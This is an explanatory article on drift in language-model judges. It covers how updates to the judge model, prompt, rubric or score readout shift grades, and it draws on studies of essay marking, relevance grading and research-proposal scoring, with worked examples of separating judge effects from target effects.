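# Drift in language-model judges that grade changing models

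## What is judge drift, and why can it look like a change in the model being graded?

Developers increasingly use a language model, called the judge, to grade the output of another model or product, called the target. The judge reads an output, such as a chatbot's reply to a customer, and returns a score or a verdict. Judge drift is a change over time in the score that the judge in use gives to the same output. It can happen when a provider updates the model behind the judge, an engineer rewrites the grading instructions, or a team switches to a newer judge. If a team watches only the average score from week to week, a rise or dip caused by judge drift looks the same as one caused by a change in the target's quality.

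### How a language model grades

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a few formats for judging. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one output on a scale, often 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. The judge can also answer a yes/no question, such as "is this sentence supported by the article?", which gives a pass or fail. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers, sometimes with a tie allowed. Teams then summarize thousands of these judgments as a mean score, a pass rate or a win rate.

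Scoring answers and comparing them in pairs can give different results. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers both ways, fifty times. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale, yet the same judges still picked winners when comparing the answers directly. A win rate can therefore look decisive when the scores are nearly tied.

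Language-model judges became popular because the alternatives were poor. Human experts are expensive, hard to scale and not always consistent. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, which is little help in grading a story or a piece of advice. A judge can grade open-ended text for almost nothing per item. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) put the cost of one call to a strong judge at about 0.16 US cents. But judges do worst when the models they compare perform similarly. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues) found that every judge's correlation with human judgments was low in such cases. This is a problem for tracking a product over time, because this month's version is usually similar to last month's.

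### What fixes a judge's score

A judge configuration consists of the model's weights (the learned numbers inside it), the software that serves them, the prompt, the rubric, the decoding settings, and the code that extracts the score from the reply. Changing any of these can shift scores even when the judge model's name and the target's outputs stay the same, though the size of the shift varies widely.

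New weights are the obvious way for a judge to change, but it can be hard to know which weights are running. Some services offer many companies' models through one interface. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that such a service may route one model name to several providers, who run the model at different numerical precision, and may switch between them without notice.

Serving software can also affect a model's answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points across five serving programs, with weights, prompts and hardware held fixed. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that in vLLM, a widely used serving program, a request's result can depend on which other requests are processed alongside it. Neither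 work measured judges, but judges run on the same software, so some effect is likely, though its size is unknown.

There is direct evidence that changing a judge's prompt or rubric can change its grades. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction cut a judge's agreement with the correct grades by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed only the range of scores the judge could give. GPT-5-mini graded the same answers to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, and the researchers converted every result to a 0–100 scale. The average was 97.4 when the judge scored from 0 to 5 and 89.9 when it scored from 0.74 to 1.48. The second range is unlikely to be used in practice, but an engineer could easily switch from 0–5 to 0–10 without considering the effect, and that change lowered the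 average to 93.3.

Some teams put several outputs into one judge prompt, and the verdict on each output can then depend on which others appear with it. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that regrouping the outputs changed verdicts 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as rewording the instruction did.

The judge's prompt and model version also interact. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied a version of Mistral-Small that gave nearly every research proposal the same score. Paraphrasing the prompt restored some of the spread, raising the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53, but made no difference to the previous version. Even a carefully tested prompt may need testing again when the judge model is updated.

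Decoding settings seem to be the smallest concern. The main one, temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and it mostly affects how much repeated scores vary. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had eleven judges mark student essays out of 1,000 at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and no judge's average moved by more than 9 points. In *AgentJudgeBench*, temperature shifted agreement by at most 0.6 points. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the choice of scale mattered more than temperature.

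The last part of the judge is the code that turns its reply into a number. Suppose a judge puts 60% probability on a score of 4 and 40% on a score of 2. The code will record 4 if it takes the most likely score, or 3.2 if it takes the average. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the average more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, so a team has a decent reason to switch, but switching will change its scores. The code also needs a rule for replies it can't read. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran debates between judges, and their code counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A. They didn't log how often this happened, so they declined to attribute the shifts they saw in verdicts to the debates. *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends that benchmark authors publish at least the score range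 and the rule for extracting a score from a reply.

### One falling number, several explanations

Suppose a team releases a new version of its chatbot in the same week that its judge changes. The figures below are invented. Each cell is the average score one judge gives to one target's outputs.

| | Old target | New target | Effect of changing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 70 | 72 | +2 |
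| New judge | 65 | 69 | +4 |
| Effect of changing the judge | −5 | −3 | +2 (interaction) |

Each judge, used alone, scores the new target higher than the old one. But the team's dashboard shows 70 last week and 69 this week, which looks like a small regression, so somebody may well propose rolling the release back.

The fall of one point has three components. The target effect is what changes when the target changes and the old judge stays: 72 − 70 = +2. The judge effect is what changes when the judge changes and the old outputs stay: 65 − 70 = −5. These two add up to −3, which would put the dashboard at 67. The remaining two points are the judge–target interaction, the part of the judge change that affects one target's outputs differently from another's:

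(69 − 65) − (72 − 70) = +2

Perhaps the new judge gives more credit for cited sources, and the new target cites more of them. Or perhaps the new judge and the new target are related models, and the judge shows family preference, a tendency to score related models' outputs higher than their quality warrants.

The dashboard has two of the four cells, and the difference between them gives one equation with three unknowns. Many other histories fit it equally well. The judge might not have changed at all, and the target might have got worse by one point. Or the target might have got worse by four points while the new judge was three points more lenient on everything, so that the missing cells would be 66 and 73 and a serious regression would look like a small drop. Collecting more outputs doesn't help distinguish these histories, because it only makes the estimates of 70 and 69 more precise.

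Filling in the other cells does help. Running the new judge on stored outputs from the old target gives the 65, which splits the one-point fall into −5 from the judge and +4 from the target as the new judge scores it. Splitting that +4 into target effect and interaction requires the fourth cell, which can be filled only if the old judge is still running. Even with the full table, the new target is better by two points on the old judge's scores and by four on the new judge's, and choosing between those figures requires evidence from outside the table, such as human ratings.

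Gu and colleagues described judge drift before it had that name. In an October 2025 revision of their 2024 survey, they called it "evaluation drift" and imagined a judge whose March version accepts an answer on a controversial topic and whose June version, after new safety training, gives the same answer a lower score. They offered this as an illustration and did not measure it. In June 2026 Li described the problem as it appears on a monitoring dashboard, where an alarm goes off and the team on call has to work out whether the product or the judge has changed. If the team gets this wrong, it could roll back a product that was working well or let a real regression through.

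A month later Yang and colleagues named it the "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". They argued that when results change after a switch of judges, you can't identify the source from accuracy figures alone. The new judge may be more capable, have different biases, fail on different kinds of item, or produce replies that the code parses differently. Their experiments kept the outputs fixed, which corresponds to reading down one column of the table. Li's dashboard follows the diagonal, where the judge and the outputs both change, so the source is harder to identify.

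The term "judge drift" does not yet have a settled meaning. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use it for a judge that stays the same but agrees less with human raters as the conversations it grades change. That is also a problem, but this judge would still give an old output the same score as before.

### Noise and fixed bias

Test–retest noise, the disagreement between two runs of the same configuration on the same items, is easy to confuse with drift. In Yagubyan's fifty repeats, an average of 13.6% of pairwise verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The median question had a rate of only 4% or 6%, depending on the judge, so a minority of questions produced most of the disagreement. Yagubyan deliberately picked pairs of similar quality, so typical grading should be less noisy.

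Averaging repeated scores reduces noise, but not always enough to separate models with close scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 200 items per task ten times with one judge. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, which is narrow but about the size of the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. Averaging does not remove drift, because a judge that has become five points harsher will still be five points harsher after a thousand repeats.

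Sunkavalli's essay data give a rough idea of how much judges contribute to variation in scores. Twelve judges each scored 977 essays three times. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% of the variance. Of the three judge-related parts, differences in the judges' average level accounted for 16.7%, disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%, and noise between repeats for 7.8%. These numbers don't transfer directly to judge drift, because the data compare different judges rather than one judge before and after an update, and students, not models, wrote the essays. Disagreements about particular texts become a judge–target interaction when they correlate with which model wrote the text.

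The other fault is a fixed bias. A judge that always scores five points too low still measures changes correctly, because the error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Li notes that most work on correcting judges assumes this kind of error.

The bias does not cancel if it depends on something that differs between targets. For example, many judges favour long answers, so an unchanged judge will score a new target higher if it simply writes more. If an update then weakens the judge's length bias, the wordier target loses more points than the terser one, which is again an interaction.

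### Correlation, kappa and severity

Before relying on a judge, developers usually compare its scores with human ratings of the same outputs. Whether that comparison can reveal a shift in the judge's scoring depends on the statistic they use. For example, human raters might score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a six-point scale. The old judge gives the same scores, but after an update the judge gives 1, 2, 3 and 4.

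Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The calculation first subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores, which removes any constant shift. The human scores and the updated judge's scores both become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the correlation is 1, as it was before the update.

Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same label, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce:

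κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76% of questions, but kappa was only 0.51, because two raters who gave each verdict as often as these judges did would have agreed about half the time by chance. In the four-answer example, the updated judge never matches the humans, and kappa drops from 1 to −0.23.

For ordered scores, researchers often prefer a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, it is 0.71 here. Weighted kappa therefore responds to the shift, but a judge that had become one point more lenient would also get 0.71, and a judge with the right average but scattered individual scores might too.

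Severity is how low a judge scores on average relative to a reference, usually human raters. The updated judge gives an average score of 2.5, while the human raters give 3.5, so the judge is one point too severe.

All twelve of Sunkavalli's judges had correlations with the human essay scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team choosing on correlation would have little reason to prefer one over another. But on the 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B (correlation 0.50) averaged 30 points above the human reference, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.53) averaged 189 points below it. A school that switched from Llama to Claude would see its average essay mark fall by 219 points even if its students wrote as well as before.

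## How far do scores move when the judge is updated?

Llama and Claude come from different companies, so a large gap between their essay marks is perhaps unsurprising. Teams more often move a judge to the next version of the same model. Sunkavalli's essay audit included five changes of roughly this kind, and the average mark for the same essays moved by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000.

### Five updates on one set of essays

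Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting any data, which left less room to pick the most dramatic comparison afterwards. The audit covered 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection released for a 2012 grading competition. The judges marked each ENEM essay three times with the same prompt, scoring each of five criteria from 0 to 200 points in steps of 40.

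Four of the updates are steps within a product line. The fifth, from Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick, crosses a model generation and is closer to a replacement. In the table, a positive change means the newer version is more lenient, and the gap is the judge's average minus the human average. Some differences are off by a point because of rounding.

| Update | Change in average | Gap to humans | Correlation with humans | Weighted kappa |
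|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | −101 → −56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −56 → −189 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −127 → −147 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148 → −23 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | +30 → −40 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

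Sunkavalli used a sign-flip permutation test to check that these shifts were not due to chance. For each essay, the test subtracts the old version's mark from the new version's. If the update made no difference, each result is as likely to be positive as negative, so flipping the signs at random should give averages much like the observed one. The test repeats the random flips many times for all five updates and records the largest average shift each time, to account for the five chances of a fluke. Each observed shift had to exceed 99% of these random maxima, and all five did.

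Even the 19-point Opus shift easily passed the significance test, because averaging over 977 essays gives a precise mean. The change on a single essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the update, so the standard error of the mean change was only about 1.5 to 3.3 points. The test shows that the shifts are real, but whether they matter depends on what the marks are used for.

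The 133-point drop equals 0.74 standard deviations of the human marks, or about two-thirds of a step on every criterion. Such shifts are more serious when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, the old Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays when the human scores would have passed them. Its successor marks 125 points higher on average, so the update alone would turn many fails into passes.

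### How far apart are human markers?

Human markers also differ in severity, so some spread among judges is normal, but the language-model judges differed far more on the ASAP essays. Two trained raters marked every essay, and their averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the essay set. The gap between the most lenient and the most severe language-model judge was 15% to 33% of the range.

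That comparison is a bit unfair to the judges, since the most and least severe of eleven judges (Sonnet 4 had become unavailable before the English marking began) will usually differ more than two people will. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'. Compared with the variation among trained raters, even the Opus update, at 1.9% of the ENEM scale, is not small, though the human figures come from a different exam in a different language.

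### Would agreement with humans have revealed the change?

Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which an update changes severity but not agreement with the human marks, so a team that monitored only agreement would miss it. The test of this prediction measured agreement with weighted kappa and counted it as unchanged if the 90% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within ±0.02. None of the five updates met that condition. In four of them the interval excluded zero, though only narrowly for Opus, so agreement had changed as well.

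The table suggests this is because weighted kappa tends to rise when a judge's average moves towards the human average and fall when it moves away. Kappa rose for Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite, which moved closer, and fell for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which moved further away. Llama went from 30 points too lenient to 40 points too severe, so it ended up about as far from the human average as it started, and its kappa was 0.38 both times.

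So the prediction did not hold in general, but a team that tracked only kappa would probably have missed Llama's 71-point drop. Correlation would have been an even worse guide, because it stayed level or rose slightly in all five updates, including the one that moved Sonnet 133 points further from the human marks.

In the audit, Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts the choice of judge. He estimated each judge's average offset on half the essays, subtracted it from that judge's marks on the other half, and ranked the judges by kappa before and after. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in kappa, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. This is weak reassurance, because the kappas of all twelve judges run only from 0.18 to 0.38, and a reversal would have to span about half that range for the test to detect it. The test also covers only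 the ranking of judges, not whether updating a judge reorders the target models it grades.

These results have two main limits. First, every judge ran on one hosted platform, Amazon Bedrock, where some of the model names can be pointed at new versions. Each shift therefore combines the effect of new weights with that of any change in the serving software. Second, the human marks for the ENEM essays are of uncertain quality. They came from websites that correct practice essays, and the dataset gives one set of marks per essay without documenting who the markers were.

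The human marks affect the kappas, the correlations and any claim that a judge is too severe, but they don't affect the measured shifts, because both versions of a judge marked the same essays and the human average cancels out. On the English essays, the best judges' correlations with one trained rater were between 0.51 and 0.69, while the other trained rater's were between 0.62 and 0.77. Some of the low correlation in Portuguese may therefore come from noisy human marks.

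### Same accuracy, different verdicts

Teams often justify upgrading a judge by the new judge's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match human labels. Yang and colleagues tested how reliably upgrades improve accuracy. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. In three of their four datasets, the judge chooses between two answers: LLMBar (419 deliberately tricky pairs), PandaLM (894 pairs), and a sample of 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The fourth has 200 answers to technical questions, labelled on three levels.

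For each step up in model size, a McNemar test compared the old and new judges on the pairwise datasets. The test uses only the items that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong, and measures whether the new judge corrected more verdicts than it spoiled. Only two of the 18 tests showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both were for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar (46.3% to 61.7%) and on Chatbot Arena.

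Further increases in size brought smaller and less regular gains. On PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 76.9% and the smallest judge scored 77.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. No MiniMax release changed pairwise accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and none of the nine tests of these releases was significant even before the correction.

The accuracy results don't show that the MiniMax versions are interchangeable, even for tracking a product, because two judges can be right equally often on different items. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge compares a target with a rival on 1,000 prompts and gets 800 right. Its successor also gets 800 right, but 100 verdicts have changed from right to wrong and another 100 from wrong to right. Accuracy is the same, and the McNemar test shows no difference because the gains and losses balance. But if all 200 changed verdicts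 now favour the target, its win rate has risen by 20 percentage points.

Upgrading a judge can make some of its correct grades wrong even when its overall accuracy improves. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied judges that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the prompts fixed and tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. With a simple prompt called UMBRELA, moving from Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite raised exact agreement with the human grades on both test collections, but 5.7% of grades went from right to wrong.

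In the gentlest highlighted update, from Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of grades went from right to wrong. Accuracy barely changed, so about as many must have gone from wrong to right. Some of these changes could be test–retest noise. Three repeat runs gave almost identical overall accuracy, but individual grades could still have differed between runs and offset each other.

At the other extreme, 28.0% of grades changed from correct to incorrect when the judge moved from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the older judge's correct grades, but the accuracy figures only add up if it is a share of all grades. Losing 28% of the correct grades would lower exact agreement by at most 17 points, but it fell by more than 20 points on both collections, from 55.8% to 35.6% on one and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the other.

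Better judges also keep some of their biases. Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in each LLMBar pair, which should not affect the verdict. The smallest Qwen judge changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax releases changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. The newest release, M2.7, had the highest rate of the MiniMax judges, though on 419 pairs a difference of three points may be chance. Yang and colleagues also padded answers with harmless generic text. Their measure of bias towards longer answers was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen and about 0.13 for MiniMax, so a team that switched from that Qwen judge to MiniMax could see wordy targets do worse relative to concise ones.

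### A failure rate that fell without a better product

Judges have moved measured failure rates both up and down at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The company uses a separate judge for each type of failure, such as a false factual claim or language too difficult for the pupil's age. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate dropped from 97% to 11% in one day. Staff had to spend time establishing that the product had not become less accurate.

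False alarms were a wider problem. Over six months the judges had flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model could not confirm 94% of those flags. The team then reworked 21 judges, choosing a model for each and softening most of the rubrics so that only clear, serious failures counted. Most judges now also run several times on each reply and flag a failure only if every run finds one.

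The team ran the old and new versions of 21 judges on the same 2,482 replies, which gave about 52,000 verdicts per version. The old judges raised 4,002 flags, a failure rate of 7.7%, and the new ones raised 88, or 0.17%. The judge for shallow answers went from flagging 54.71% of the replies to flagging 0.12%. Anyone who saw only the failure rate would mistake this change in the judges for an almost complete repair of the product.

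In this case the lower figure is probably more accurate. When the team checked the flags, it found 24 real failures among the original 4,002 and 43 among the final 88, so false flags fell by 99%, from 3,978 to 45. The new judges also caught all 570 replies that the team had written or generated to contain severe failures, but this test provides little evidence about how many milder failures they miss.

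The exact size of the cut is somewhat uncertain because the team checked the later flags entirely by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier ones. It also tuned the judges on the same replies that it used to measure the result, and it did not test the three changes separately across all the judges. In an early trial on three judges, requiring a flag in three runs instead of one, with the rubric unchanged, cut flags by about 40%. If false alarms were independent from run to run, this requirement would have removed nearly all of them, so a judge evidently repeats many of its mistakes. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes account for most of the reduction in flags.

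### Does a newer judge mark harder?

In the essay results, newer judges were not consistently stricter, so a team could not guess from an update alone which way its scores would move. Two of the five updates made the judge more lenient and three made it more severe. The scores Claude Sonnet gave rose by 45 points after one update and fell by 133 after a later one.

Whether an update raises or lowers scores can depend on the essays. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more lenient than 4.5 on the English essays, with average marks 18.4% of the score range below the human raters instead of 21.7%, but much more severe on the Portuguese essays. The other three updates with English data moved scores in the same direction in both languages. The English figures are less dependable because rewording the rubric considerably changed the judges' order of severity, but the reversal is a good reason not to apply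 a correction from one task to another.

The effect of an update also depends on the prompt. The update to GPT-5 Mini that made the judge much worse under UMBRELA improved exact agreement under EXAM, a prompt that has the judge work through a list of questions about each passage. On one collection, exact agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%.

The newer judge was more lenient in *MM-tau-p²* (2026), where GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 judged the same customer-service conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. GPT-5 gave higher pass rates in nearly every condition, by up to 17 percentage points for telecoms calls. It tended to accept that an agent had tried everything before passing the customer to a human, which was sometimes right but sometimes excused a failure. The two judges differed less on retail tasks, which were clearer.

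*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern, with GPT-5 more generous than GPT-4.1 about whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal. This brought its scores closer to the human ones on that measure. But it missed more cases in which an agent did something irreversible without asking for confirmation. Whether the newer judge is an improvement depends on which of these a team is monitoring.

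Zhang and Yang compared neighbouring versions in three model families and concluded that "recency does not imply a direction", so a newer judge may give higher or lower scores than the one it replaces. Some of the updates also changed which outputs ranked highest and how finely the judge distinguished between outputs, which an average cannot show.

Changing the judge doesn't always move scores much. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to regrade stored answers that GPT-5.4 had graded. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of about 437,000 verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 percentage points, even though switching to another company's model might be expected to matter more than an update. At least some of these tests have a fixed right answer, such as true or false, which leaves a judge little room to be strict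 or generous. Judges have much more room when grading essays and customer conversations, where scores could realistically shift by a tenth of the scale in either direction.

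## Is an updated judge just stricter or more lenient?

An updated judge is sometimes just stricter or more lenient, but you can't tell from the average score. If an update lowers the average by five points, adding five points back fixes the comparison only if every output lost about five points. Zhang and Yang tested this on updates to three judges. Qwen became more lenient on weak and strong work alike. Gemma became stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work, and Mistral-Small began to give almost everything the same score.

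### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe the score s that a judge gives to an output x with one formula:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the output on each criterion, such as the soundness, evidence and novelty of a research proposal. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, and w · z(x) is the weighted total. The offset b adds the same amount to every total. The function g converts the total into the reported score, and a higher total always gives a higher score. A team sees only the score, but an update can change w, b or g.

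The invented example below has five proposals and two criteria, soundness and novelty. The old judge weights the criteria equally, uses no offset, and reports the total unchanged. Each of the last three columns changes one part of this formula.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Offset raised by 1 | Soundness weighted at 75% | g flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
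| B | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | | | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Raising the offset by one point adds one point to every proposal's score. The ranking stays the same, and subtracting one point recovers the old scores.

Changing how much each criterion counts can reorder the proposals. If soundness counts for three quarters of the total, proposal A rises from 4 to 5 (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2) and B falls from 5 to 4. C also overtakes D, so a team that funds the top two proposals would now choose C and E instead of D and E. The average score is still 6, so tracking it would not reveal the change.

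Flattening g reduces the judge's resolution, which is its ability to give different scores to different work. In the last column, the flattened g puts the totals so close together that they all round to 7. The average rises by one point, as it did when the offset changed, but subtracting a point here makes all five scores 6.

No formula based on the old scores alone can undo a change in order. Suppose another proposal, F, has 4 for soundness and 8 for novelty. The old judge gives both C and F a 6, but the judge that favours soundness gives C a 7 and F a 5. A formula that uses only the old scores must give C and F the same result.

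Zhang and Yang prove more generally that if the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, some increasing function converts every old score into the new one. Otherwise, if the outputs are varied enough, every increasing function gets the order of at least one pair wrong. They show this by finding two outputs where the second has a higher total than the first under the old weights but a lower total under the new ones. A and B are such a pair. B scores three points lower than A on soundness and five points higher on novelty, so its total is one point higher than A's under the old weights and one point lower under the new ones.

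Exam boards see similar problems in human markers. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, found that some markers' accuracy changed during the marking of a 2002 American exam in English literature, while others changed how they used the categories on the scale. Jin and Eckes (2022) describe markers whose scores bunch around the middle more than the work justifies, so the scores distinguish less well between stronger and weaker work.

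### Three updates, one set of proposals

The study's proposals come from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. A language model extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments in nearly the original wording and left out the results. The conference reviewers' soundness scores served as labels.

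Zhang and Yang froze 348 proposals. They used 48 as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The main results for Qwen and Gemma come from a separate pool of 220, chosen without regard to flaws, and those for Mistral come from all 300 proposals outside the anchor set.

All six judges have openly available weights, and the researchers pinned each version with a hash (a fingerprint of the model files) so the weights could not change during the study. Each pair of versions used the same prompt and decoding settings. The researchers also preregistered the study, locking the prompts, analysis code and planned tests before each stage. They added some analyses after seeing results, and those are weaker evidence.

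Papers use different sign conventions, so the table below gives the direction of each shift in words. Zhang and Yang subtract the new score from the old one, so a positive gap means the newer judge is stricter, while a positive shift in Sunkavalli's essay results means it is more lenient. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Separation is the difference between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, relative to the spread within each group.

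| Update | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation of clean and flawed | Tied pairs after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B → 3.6 27B | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B → 4 31B | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 24B → 3.2 24B | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 86% |

Qwen's update is the closest to a change of origin, in which every score shifts by the same amount. The shift was almost the same on the anchors and the pool, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.43 SD on the pool. When the researchers split the pool into thirds by the reviewers' overall scores, the new version was more lenient in every third, by 0.23 SD on the weakest proposals and 0.41 SD on the strongest. The old version had marked clean proposals too low, so some of the new leniency is probably an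 improvement.

Gemma's average is much less informative. Its shift towards strictness on the anchors was barely significant, and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. On the pool, the interval runs from 0.03 SD more lenient to 0.26 SD stricter, so the average may not have moved. But the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third.

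The likely reason is that the old Gemma overrated flawed proposals, which is a common fault. Ho and colleagues asked twelve models to classify proposals from the full collection, and with an ordinary prompt the models passed an average of 74% of those that reviewers had marked as unsound. The new Gemma separates good proposals from bad much better. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness marks, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. It is the best judge in the study, but a team that switched to it would still have trouble comparing its scores with the old judge's.

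A judge can become stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones without changing their order. For example, if it stretched the invented scores from 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 to 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, the ranking would stay the same, so the reversal between weak and strong proposals doesn't by itself prove that the order changed. Zhang and Yang treat the reversal as the clearest sign of an order change, but they have better evidence in the rankings themselves and in their failed attempts to convert old scores into new ones.

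### The judge that stopped discriminating

The release notes for Mistral-Small 3.2 would not have prepared a team for how its scoring changed. The model card, reproduced by Ollama, a service for running open models, calls 3.2 a "minor update" that should match or slightly improve on 3.1 outside a few listed areas. Yet 93% of the new version's scores on the research proposals were a single number. The average shift of 0.45 SD towards leniency describes this change poorly. Even on the anchors, where the average moved further, the median change per proposal was zero.

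Zhang and Yang checked whether their own pipeline was at fault. All 252 pool replies they examined were readable and of ordinary length. The written rationales were specific to each proposal, and two rationales typically shared less than 5% of their three-word phrases. When they asked for a list of defects and no score, the new version found an average of 8.75 defects in flawed anchors and 8.0 in clean ones. The old version had found fewer in the flawed anchors (11.7) than in the clean ones (12.5). So the new version could still tell the proposals apart, perhaps better than before, but its scores no longer reflected the difference.

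Temperature made little difference. With the original prompt, the spread of the scores stayed between 0.31 and 0.35 points at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1, compared with 0.94 for the old version. Paraphrasing the prompt restored part of the spread. It also raised the separation between clean and flawed anchors to between 0.92 and 1.64, depending on the temperature, above the old version's 0.73 with the original prompt. A team might therefore fix such a judge by rewording its prompt, but it would first have to notice the problem, and reading a sample of the rationales would not help much because they looked fine.

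How a judge reports its score may explain part of this. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that keeping only the most likely score, a readout rule mentioned earlier, can give two answers the same score even when the judge's probabilities for the possible scores differ between them.

Other judges also bunch their scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several models grade solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 judges gave mostly scores near 10, while two of OpenAI's open models used much of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judges often gave the preferred answer in a pair more than 8 out of 10, and the rejected answer scored only slightly lower. Mistral-Small is unusual because a minor update changed it from a judge that used several scores to one that almost always gave the same score.

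Yang and colleagues' pairwise tests would not have detected this collapse of the rating scale, because they measured how accurately a judge picks the better of two answers, and a judge doesn't use a rating scale to do that.

### Did the shortlist change more than it would have anyway?

A team that uses a judge to make a shortlist cares more about which proposals get onto it than about the average score. Zhang and Yang compared the top 30% of proposals under each version of the judge. The update replaced 37% of the list for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Two lists drawn at random would differ by 70% on average.

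Some of this turnover is test–retest noise, which the researchers measured by running every version over its pool again. The table compares turnover between two runs of the same version with turnover between versions.

| Update | Old version, two runs | New version, two runs | Old version against new | Excess over average of the repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 24% | 29% | 38% | 12 points |
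| Gemma | 24% | 11% | 52% | 35 points |
| Mistral | 38% | 3% | 34% | 14 points |

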